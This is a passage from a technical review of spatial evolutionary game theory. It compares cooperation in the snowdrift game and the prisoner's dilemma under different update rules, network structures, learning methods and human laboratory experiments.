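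With eight neighbours, cooperators disappear under birth-death updating at r = 7/8. This is the same limit as the earlier one for a pair of doves on a network without clustering, because the comparison is the same: when cooperators are very rare, a cooperator and a defector next to each other each have one cooperating neighbour on average.

As k increases, m shrinks and the network matters less. The range of r in which both strategies survive under birth-death updating, from 1/k to (k - 1)/k, also widens. The equation requires at least three neighbours, but if we extend the two limits to k = 2, they meet at r = 1/2, which is also where defection replaces cooperation in the earlier result for imitation on a ring.

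For other snowdrift payoffs, birth-death updating on a network helps cooperators if S is greater than T - 1. So even in this simple case, whether a network helps cooperators depends on S and T as well as on the update rule.

The equation gives the same answer for all networks with k neighbours per player, whether or not those neighbours are linked to each other. It therefore can't explain why Tomassini and colleagues found fewer doves on the lattice than on the random graph at high r under proportional updating.

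### The rule b/c > k

For the prisoner's dilemma with S = -r and T = 1 + r, the changed payoffs give cooperators an advantage of m - r, whatever the share of cooperators. Either everyone ends up cooperating or everyone ends up defecting. Under birth-death updating, m is negative and defectors always win. Under death-birth updating, cooperators win if

b/c > k,

so the benefit must exceed the cost multiplied by the number of neighbours.

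Hauert derives the rule by comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for an empty site. The cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour, which gives it an extra benefit b, while cooperating with all k neighbours costs it ck. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if b > ck.

On the common scale, the rule means r < 1/(k - 1), or r < 1/7 with eight neighbours. Under imitation, b/c must exceed k + 2, which means r < 1/9 with eight neighbours. One of the three thresholds for best-takes-over on the Moore lattice is also 1/7, because both values come from comparing a cooperator with a defector that has one fewer cooperating neighbour. But a straight edge of cooperators can advance under best-takes-over for r up to 1/3.

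The all-or-nothing outcome depends on the choice of payoffs. In Nowak and May's game, with S = 0, death-birth updating on a network with eight neighbours gives a stable mixture at T = 1.5, with about 28% cooperators. Ohtsuki and Nowak also give an example of a true prisoner's dilemma in which half the players cooperate, and another in which the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.

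In simulations with 100 players, the rule b/c > k predicted well when cooperators had an advantage, but Hauert notes that it was slightly too optimistic. It also predicted well on scale-free networks if k was the average number of neighbours, although the derivation assumes that every player has the same number.

### Exact results for finite populations

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, chance eventually removes one of the strategies, and under very weak selection this can happen before payoffs have much effect. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* shows this on a 100 × 100 lattice under death-birth updating. One strategy soon took over when selection was very weak, but both persisted when selection was ten times stronger.

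Chen (2020) proved in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* that large finite populations follow a replicator equation under death-birth updating if w is much smaller than 1 but much larger than 1/N, where N is the number of players. With 10,000 players, 1/N is 0.0001.

The proof covers any payoffs and many kinds of networks, including some with triangles and some where players have different numbers of neighbours. For the prisoner's dilemma on random networks where everyone has k neighbours, it confirms the rule b/c > k. It does not confirm the explicit formula for m in the snowdrift game, and it gives no useful result for two-dimensional lattices, which most of the simulations used.

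Other exact results concern the probability that a single cooperator's strategy will take over a whole population of N individuals. If payoffs have no effect, this probability is 1/N for a cooperator at a random site. Selection favours cooperation in this sense if it raises the probability above 1/N.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) solves this problem for weak selection on any network. The method traces each player's strategy back in time through the neighbours it was copied from, and this path is a random walk on the network. When two players' paths meet, their strategies have a common source.

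Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times until two such paths meet if they start one, two or three random steps apart. In the prisoner's dilemma under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if b/c is above t₂/(t₃ - t₁), provided that t₃ is larger than t₁.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for any values of R, S, T and P, including those of the snowdrift game. Its additional term is S + T - R - P multiplied by an average of the times at which three paths meet. On the common scale, S + T - R - P is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the snowdrift game, so the snowdrift game requires information about groups of three players, while pairs are enough for the prisoner's dilemma.

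The two games can also lead to different outcomes on the same network. On a star, where every other player is linked only to a central hub, selection never favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, however large b/c is. Zhang and colleagues found that if players sometimes play the snowdrift game instead, selection favours cooperation when b/c is large enough. They attribute this to the cost of mutual defection in the snowdrift game, which weakens a defecting hub.

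These conditions don't tell us whether a network raises the share of cooperators above 1 - r. For two strategies under weak selection, a cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than the reverse if

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ is a number that depends on the network and the update rule. With R = 1 and P = 0, only the difference between T and S matters. *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (2023) therefore finds the same threshold for the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, and its simulations agree. Yet in a large well-mixed population, the two strategies coexist in the snowdrift game, while one takes over in the stag hunt.

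In the snowdrift game, the condition is equivalent to more than half of a large population cooperating. In a well-mixed population, this requires r < 1/2. For death-birth updating with eight neighbours, it requires r < 9/14, or about 0.64. By this standard, selection does not favour cooperation at r = 0.7, although the network raises the share of cooperators from 30% to 44%.

Hauert gives another argument that the chance of taking over is a poor measure for the snowdrift game. Except in very small populations, cooperators and defectors can coexist for so long that even a likely takeover may take far too long to matter.

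The exact methods also need a lot of computing power. According to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, the largest population in a reported calculation of this kind had about 5,000 players, while a laptop can easily simulate 160,000.

### When payoffs matter more

Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that their result for birth-death updating agrees with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that structure can harm cooperation in the snowdrift game. The agreement is only qualitative, because structure switches from helping to harming cooperation at r = 0.5 in the weak-selection calculation, but between about 0.1 and 0.15 in simulations with the replicator rule.

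The results differ partly because the replicator rule has no weak-selection version. Multiplying all payoffs by a small number shrinks both the difference between two players' payoffs and the constant Φ by which the rule divides it, so the probability of copying stays the same. Under the replicator rule, players also never copy a neighbour who earned less, whereas under weak selection they do so almost half the time.

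Hauert compares pair approximation with simulations of this rule on a lattice with four neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, the approximation correctly predicts that cooperators can survive but greatly overestimates how many do. In the simulations, cooperators disappeared at r = 0.076, so they survived only when b was more than about 14 times c.

In the snowdrift game, the approximation reproduces the overall loss of cooperation but not the disappearance of cooperators at about r = 0.68. With four neighbours, a lone cooperator can spread if r is below 3/5, and a pair can spread if r is below 3/4. The value of 0.68 lies between these two limits.

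These simulations also show that the chance of taking over can be misleading. Under the replicator rule, a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is less likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no effect, yet cooperators and defectors can coexist on the lattice for a very long time.

Hauert's simulations of games in groups of five showed that the difference between birth-death and death-birth updating persists when selection is strong. In well-mixed populations, the two rules and the replicator rule gave nearly the same results, so the differences arise from the lattice.

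Under weak selection, birth-death updating should have no effect in the two-player snowdrift game at r = 0.5, where half of a well-mixed population cooperates. It helped cooperators in those of Hauert's games where half of a well-mixed population also cooperates. Those games differed in both group size and strength of selection, so the result doesn't contradict the equation, but it shows that the figures for pairs may not hold for groups.

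Hauert also found that clustering alone doesn't guarantee more cooperation. In one snowdrift-type game under the replicator rule, groups of only cooperators or only defectors were much more common than expected by chance, but the overall share of cooperators on the lattice stayed at about half.

### A few cooperators among defectors

The calculations for a single cooperator give the odds that it takes over, but not how its strategy spreads across a lattice. *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010) simulates this process for both games. Each simulation started with a small square of cooperators in the middle of a Moore lattice of defectors. Players used the replicator rule with total payoffs and updated one at a time. An invasion counted as successful if the cooperators reached the edge of the lattice.

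Successful invasions had two stages. The number of cooperators first grew very slowly while the original square broke up and the players rearranged themselves. Once this local pattern had settled, the cooperators' territory expanded at a steady speed in all directions, so their number grew with the square of time. Behind the advancing front, the mixture of cooperators and defectors hardly changed.

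In the prisoner's dilemma, Fu and colleagues started with squares of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 15 × 15 cooperators and found that larger squares were more likely to survive, especially when cooperation was costly. No group survived when c/b was above about 0.15 (r above about 0.18). Close to this limit, the surviving clusters had about 60 members. Under best-takes-over at the same payoffs, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators is large enough to start growing.

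In the snowdrift game, the size of the initial group of cooperators did not affect whether they could invade. Even a lone cooperator could start an invasion below r = 7/9, the limit derived earlier, and no group succeeded above it.

The prisoner's dilemma result also shows that the rule b/c > k doesn't extend to the replicator rule. With eight neighbours, cooperators survived if b was about seven times c, while with four neighbours b had to be 14 times c. More neighbours made survival easier here, probably because only the lattice with eight neighbours has clustering.

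To compare the shapes of the clusters, Fu and colleagues counted the links between cooperators within a cluster, I, and the links from the cluster to defectors, O. They then calculated

(2I - O)/(2I + O).

The result is positive if the members of a cluster have more links to cooperators than to defectors. It is -1 for a lone cooperator, 0.11 for a 3 × 3 block and 0.64 for an 8 × 8 block.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
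|---|---|---|
| Low cost | One large cluster with strips of defectors inside, for r below about 0.06 | One large cluster with scattered single defectors inside, for r below about 0.35 |
| Higher cost | Many separate, compact clusters | Many small, branching clusters |
| Close to extinction | Clusters of about 60 | Mostly one or two cooperators |
| Shape measure | Always above 0.5 | Negative for r above about 0.32 |

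A value above 0.5 means that cooperators have at least three times as many links to each other as to defectors. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma therefore survive only if, on average, about six or more of their eight neighbours cooperate.

Fu and colleagues correctly interpret the negative values in the snowdrift game as a sign that cooperators are next to defectors more often than to each other. But these values don't show that the two types are mixed more evenly than chance would produce. In a random arrangement with a share x of cooperators, the measure is 2x - 1, which is negative whenever cooperators are in the minority. Hauert's 2006 comparison with random groups is a better test. In the snowdrift-type game where the lattice reduced cooperation most, Hauert found fewer cooperators in each group than chance would produce.

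Pair approximation again worked better for the snowdrift game, where it predicted the shape measure well except near extinction. It did poorly in the prisoner's dilemma, where compact clusters contain many triangles. A refined version that accounts for clustering was only slightly better. Neither version represents distance, so they can't reproduce the steady advance of the front.

Fu and colleagues suggest that biologists could use these shapes to tell the games apart in microbes, whose payoffs are often difficult to measure. Compact patches of cooperators would point to a prisoner's dilemma, and branching ones to a snowdrift game.

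This test could work when cooperation is fairly costly and the microbes spread much as they would under the replicator or Fermi rule, which gave similar results. It would fail when r is low, because cooperators then form one large cluster in both games. It would also fail under synchronous best-takes-over, where a 3 × 3 block of cooperators grows into a full square in the snowdrift game for any r below 5/6.

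## Players who do not copy the best, and what people do in experiments

Copying makes two neighbours alike, but in the snowdrift game the best reply to a neighbour is the opposite of its move. Szolnoki, Xie and colleagues (2011) point out in *Imitating emotions instead of strategies in spatial games elevates social welfare* that a defector surrounded by cooperators earns a lot, but a player surrounded by defectors makes a mistake by copying that defector.

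Suppose cooperators and defectors alternate in a checkerboard pattern on a lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods, so that each player's four neighbours all use the other strategy. In a snowdrift game with r = 0.5, a cooperator earns 4 × 0.5 = 2 and a defector earns 4 × 1.5 = 6. Nobody can gain by changing alone, because a cooperator would earn 0 by defecting and a defector would earn only 4 by cooperating. Under synchronous best-takes-over, however, all the cooperators copy their higher-earning neighbours at once, and everyone earns 0 from then on. Under the replicator rule, each cooperator switches with probability (6 - 2)/6 = 2/3 in the first round.

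Players on the checkerboard earn 4 on average, as much as if everyone cooperated, because someone clears the snow in every pair and the total labour is the same whether one driver does it or both share it. Copying the best earner therefore destroys a stable arrangement that is as productive as full cooperation.

### Choosing the best reply

Players can avoid this mistake by working out their own best reply. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues (2005), in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, gave players a rule called myopic best response. Each player checks which strategy would earn more if its neighbours kept their current ones. It needs to know what its neighbours did, but not what they earned.

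If m of a player's n neighbours cooperate, the player earns m + (n - m)(1 - r) by cooperating and m(1 + r) by defecting. The difference is

n(1 - r) - m,

so cooperating pays more when the share of cooperators among the neighbours is below 1 - r. Each player thus applies the well-mixed benchmark to its own neighbourhood.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on square lattices with four or eight neighbours. Players updated one after another in random order. A player who could do better by switching strategy did so with probability p, which affected only how fast the population settled. Cooperators survived at every r between 0 and 1, whereas under the replicator rule they die out at high r. With eight neighbours, about 70% of players cooperated at r = 0.2 and about 30% at r = 0.8, compared with 80% and 20% in a well-mixed population.

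Cooperation cannot disappear under this rule, because a defector with no cooperating neighbours always gains by cooperating and can switch even if there is no cooperator left to copy. At r = 0.8 with eight neighbours, n(1 - r) is 1.6, so a defector stays a defector only if at least two of its neighbours cooperate. Each cooperator has at most eight defecting neighbours, so a settled population needs at least one cooperator for every four defectors, which means at least 20% of players cooperate. The lattice therefore cannot reduce cooperation below the well-mixed level at this r.

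The same argument with the strategies swapped shows that cooperation cannot exceed 80% at r = 0.2. Under best response, defectors at r behave exactly as cooperators do at 1 - r. If half the players start as cooperators, the expected shares of cooperators at r and 1 - r therefore add up to 100%, as the simulated 70% and 30% do.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, reproduced both these results and those of Hauert and Doebeli, using the same lattice and starting conditions. They then simulated best response on lattices, random graphs, small-world networks and scale-free networks. When half the players started as cooperators, the network made almost no difference in any quarter of the S-T plane. In the snowdrift quarter, cooperation changed in steps that differed slightly between networks, because the number of cooperating neighbours must be a whole number.

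Roca and colleagues also stress that average cooperation over the snowdrift quarter matched that of a well-mixed population. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the symmetry between cooperators and defectors makes the average 50% on any network. The close match at individual values of S and T is more informative. In the prisoner's dilemma the result is trivial, because defecting is always the best reply, so everyone ends up defecting.

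Other rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs are also less sensitive to network structure. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* finds this for players who compare their own payoff with a target and change strategy if they are dissatisfied. A network can affect these players only through the games they play, because they do not copy their neighbours.

### A contest between imitators and best responders

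Best response makes more use of the snowdrift payoffs, but players who use it may still decline in number when they compete with imitators. *Imitate or innovate* (Danku, Wang and Szolnoki, 2018) tested this on a lattice where each player had four neighbours. Imitators used the Fermi rule. Best responders used the same formula to compare their payoff with what the other strategy would have earned them. Players could also adopt a neighbour's way of updating, with a probability that depended on the difference in their payoffs.

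When neither method had an extra cost, best responders took over in most of the snowdrift quarter. Imitators won only when T was close to 1, where they formed large areas of cooperators. Best responders formed checkerboard-like patterns, in which each defector had cooperating neighbours. More noise in copying shrank the region where imitators won, because errors broke up their blocks of cooperators but did little harm to the checkerboard.

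A cost of 0.1 for using best response made the outcome less regular. At S = 0.8, imitators won at T = 1.15, best responders at 1.45, imitators again at 1.7 and best responders again at 1.9. At T = 1.7, defecting imitators still had many cooperators to exploit and earned enough to spread. At T = 1.9, most of these cooperators had disappeared, while best-responding defectors still had cooperators to exploit.

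Danku and colleagues left out the prisoner's dilemma because nearly everyone defects in it under both methods. The imitators in their study also copied one random neighbour, so the contest doesn't show how best-takes-over would do. On a Moore lattice, synchronous best-takes-over supports much more cooperation in the snowdrift game than the Fermi rule does, so imitators who used it might win in a larger region.

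Imitation can also work well in the snowdrift game if players copy something other than a fixed move. In Szolnoki and colleagues' model, each player has one probability of cooperating with neighbours who earn less and another for neighbours who earn more. Players copy these probabilities from successful neighbours. In most of the snowdrift quarter, everyone ended up cooperating with poorer neighbours and defecting against richer ones.

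With this shared rule, one player in each pair cooperates and the other defects, unless their payoffs are equal. The players therefore divide the work even though they have all copied the same rule. Imitation suits the snowdrift game badly when players copy a single move and use it against everyone.

### Learning from experience

Players can also learn from their own past payoffs. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a player keeps an estimate Q of how much each action is worth. After taking an action and earning W, it changes that action's estimate to

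(1 - α)Q + α(W + γM),

where M is the estimated value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how much a new payoff counts, and γ sets how much the future counts. If γ = 0, α = 0.1 and Q = 0.5, for example, a payoff of 1 raises the estimate to 0.55. The player usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other, so a strategy that has disappeared can return.

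In a 2007 paper, Wang and colleagues repeated much of the three-rule comparison by Tomassini and colleagues and also compared best-takes-over with Q-learning. Their main results are for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs rescaled so that R = 1, P = 0 and S = -0.5, with T between 1 and 2.5. Under best-takes-over, replacing 37 of the 900 links in a small-world network completely changed how many players cooperated and where. Hardly anyone cooperated when T was above 1.75. Under Q-learning, cooperation stayed fairly stable as T rose, and its level did not differ significantly between small-world and scale-free networks. They report the same contrast for the hawk-dove game.

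To find out which part of Q-learning mattered, they changed best-takes-over in two steps. They first let players compare total payoffs from all past rounds instead of just the last one. This raised cooperation but widened the gap between the two kinds of network. They then made players occasionally do the opposite of the neighbour they had selected, and the gap nearly closed.

Some of this second effect follows directly from the added randomness. If everyone defects and players do the opposite of their chosen neighbour 5% of the time, about 5% will cooperate on any network. The rest presumably comes from other players copying these new cooperators.

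Later studies of the prisoner's dilemma show that Q-learning has no single outcome either. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two-player games that end in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on the learning rate α and the discount factor γ. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cooperation on a lattice never fell to zero as the temptation to defect rose, and it increased when more sites were empty.

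*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports that cooperation was highest with about three or four neighbours, both on lattices and on scale-free networks. Players who use Q-learning may therefore be less sensitive to how a network is wired but still sensitive to how many neighbours they have. In *NetworkGames* (2025), where language models with assigned personalities played both games, regular networks produced the most cooperation.

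Q-learners meet the same neighbours many times, so their estimates also reflect how those neighbours respond to them. Some of their cooperation may come from this repeated contact. Repeated contact may also explain some of the cooperation among people, who can remember what a partner did and reward or punish it. In the imitation models, by contrast, a player keeps the same move until the update rule changes it.

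### Pairs of people in the two games

Kümmerli and colleagues compared the two games in repeated play, using the payoffs from the worked example near the start. At the University of Lausanne, 96 students played in anonymous pairs, 24 pairs to each game. Each pair played 12 rounds without knowing when the game would end. On the common scale, the snowdrift game had r = 0.5 and the prisoner's dilemma had r = 1/3.

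The students cooperated 48% of the time in the snowdrift game and 29% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The predictions for a single round are 50% and 0%. Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that repetition raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but only maintains it in the snowdrift game. But they compared the students with theory, not with other students who played only once, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from a general willingness to cooperate.

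The students' 48% cooperation rate did not typically come from taking turns. Two drivers who took turns shovelling would each cooperate half the time and earn 200 per round on average, the same as for mutual cooperation. The students averaged about 145 per round, which means that both players defected in about 27% of rounds. On average, partners avoided mutual defection no better than chance, since two players who each cooperated at random 48% of the time would also both defect in 0.52², or 27%, of rounds.

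Kümmerli and colleagues also looked for two well-known repeated-game strategies, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. A Pavlov player keeps its move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. After defecting against a cooperator, a tit-for-tat player cooperates while a Pavlov player defects again, so the researchers classified players by how often they cooperated in this situation.

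| | Tit-for-tat-like | Pavlov-like | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift game | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 15 | 26 |

The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the games. In both, players with either strategy earned more than the rest. The Pavlov group is hard to interpret because someone who always defects also defects again after exploiting a cooperator. Players in this group cooperated much less after mutual defection than Pavlov requires, so some may have been frequent defectors.

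The prizes may also have affected behaviour. Only the four highest earners in each game received money, between 10 and 40 Swiss francs. Kümmerli and colleagues say that paying everyone by results might change the rates of cooperation, but they expect the difference between the games to remain. Pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the snowdrift game. None of these groups of pairs had more than 12 pairs.

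### People on lattices and networks

The students in Lausanne had one partner each, so their choices don't show whether a network helps cooperation. Other researchers have put people on lattices, but had them play the prisoner's dilemma. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) used small groups. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) used a single large lattice and modelled their experiment on Nowak and May's simulations. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) varied whether people could see what their neighbours had earned.

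| Experiment | People | Lattice | Rounds | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400, in groups of 16 | 4 × 4, four neighbours | 25 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 13 × 13, eight neighbours | 47, 60 and 58 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 144, in groups of 16 | 4 × 4, four neighbours | 50 | 1.25 | -0.25 |

The table gives T and S after rescaling to R = 1 and P = 0. In each round, people chose one move to play against all their neighbours, as in the simulations, but nobody told them how to choose it.

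Traulsen and colleagues kept neighbours fixed in 15 groups and changed them every round in the other 10. About 70% of people cooperated at the start in both cases. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two conditions.

In the large experiment, the same 169 people played first with fixed neighbours, then with new neighbours every round, and finally with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50% in the first part, fell to around 20% after about 25 rounds, and stayed there throughout the second part. In the third part it started at 32% and fell again. Fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating, but the effect didn't last. Grujić and colleagues also simulated best-takes-over with the same payoffs and lattice size. The simulations ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, depending on the starting pattern, and never near the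 20% seen in the experiment.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, extended the test to 1,229 people, some on a lattice and others on a scale-free network. Neither network promoted cooperation. The researchers found that people responded to their neighbours' moves but not to their neighbours' payoffs, which would explain why hubs did not have the influence they have in simulations.

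Grujić and Lenaerts also cite some contrary evidence, a 2014 study by Rand and others which concluded that fixed networks can support human cooperation if b/c is larger than the number of neighbours. The same condition applies to death-birth updating under weak selection. The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues did not meet it, since b/c was 3 and people had four neighbours. The experiment with 169 people did not meet it either, since the corresponding ratio was 5.7 and people had eight neighbours.

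Grujić and Lenaerts therefore chose b/c = 5 and gave each player four neighbours. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation but found only 30% to 40%. They say the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also met the condition and still had little cooperation. Grujić and Lenaerts had no groups with changing neighbours for comparison, so their result shows that cooperation was lower than predicted, but not that the lattice had no effect.

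### How often people copied the best neighbour

In the first rounds of the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, 62% of choices were consistent with best-takes-over. The share inconsistent with it fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to about 15% by the end.

These figures overstate how much people copied, because there are only two moves and a random choice matches the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that for every random choice that contradicts the rule, another agrees with it by chance. On that assumption, only 24% of the first choices were true imitation, rising to about 70% at the end.

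Even the later figure may be too high. Defectors usually earn the most in the prisoner's dilemma, so a person who has settled on defection will nearly always appear to copy the best neighbour. People also often switched when they had no other strategy to copy: when all four neighbours had made the same move as they had, cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. In simulations with this much random choice, the level of cooperation was almost the same whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

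Grujić and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they counted the choices consistent with best-takes-over, then shuffled people's positions on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of moves, and counted again. More than 70% of the real choices were consistent with the rule, but this was not significantly higher than in the shuffled data. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they had copied the best neighbour. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* found no significant evidence for best-takes-over or for pairwise comparison rules such as the Fermi rule in any of three experiments.

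The experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts suggests that payoffs have some influence. They showed neighbours' earnings to 80 people and hid them from 64. The overall distribution of cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but people who saw the earnings reacted more strongly to differences in earnings. In the fitted model, a person switches about 29% of the time when their neighbours earned the same as they did. If the neighbours earned 10 points more, out of a possible 24, this rises to about 35% when earnings are hidden and 44% when they are visible.

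Under best-takes-over, a player would instead be certain to switch as soon as a neighbour with the other strategy earned the most. Grujić and Lenaerts consider a gradual rule such as the Fermi rule more realistic, though they note that people may have reacted emotionally to earning less rather than imitated anyone. They treated every choice as a separate observation, but choices by the same person or group are not independent, so the statistical evidence is weaker than their very small p-values suggest.

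### Responding to what neighbours did

Grujić and colleagues found that a different rule, which they call moody conditional cooperation, described many people better. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the third part of the experiment, they cooperated again more than half the time if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected seldom cooperated, however many of their neighbours had. In the third part, 91 of the 169 people behaved this way, while 69 always or mostly defected and nine always or mostly cooperated.

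*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) reports simulations with a mixture of these types. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. This supports the view that the network matters much less when people don't compare payoffs.

Conditional cooperation may arise from repeated play with the same neighbours. When neighbours changed every round in the large experiment, people who had cooperated were no longer more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Rewarding neighbours for cooperating makes little sense if they are replaced before the next round. However, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data from the 400 students and found no significant difference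 in how people changed strategy between fixed and changing neighbours.

Group size may explain why the two experiments disagree. In a group of 16, a person had a 4/15 chance (about 27%) of meeting any given member again in the next round, even when neighbours changed. In a group of 169, the chance was 8/168 (about 5%), so reciprocity was much more useful in the small groups.

Judging by these experiments, best-takes-over is a poor model of how people behave in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Best response has little support either, because it would lead everyone to defect, and at least some people kept cooperating. Roca and colleagues had suggested that real economic behaviour would depend little on the network because it is closer to best response. Behaviour in the experiments did depend little on the network, but most of the evidence points to conditional cooperation as the reason.

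None of these lattice experiments used the snowdrift game, where it would be easier to tell the rules apart. In the prisoner's dilemma, best-takes-over and best response usually both lead to defection. In a snowdrift game, a cooperator whose neighbours all defect would switch to defection under best-takes-over if one of them earns more, but would keep cooperating under best response.
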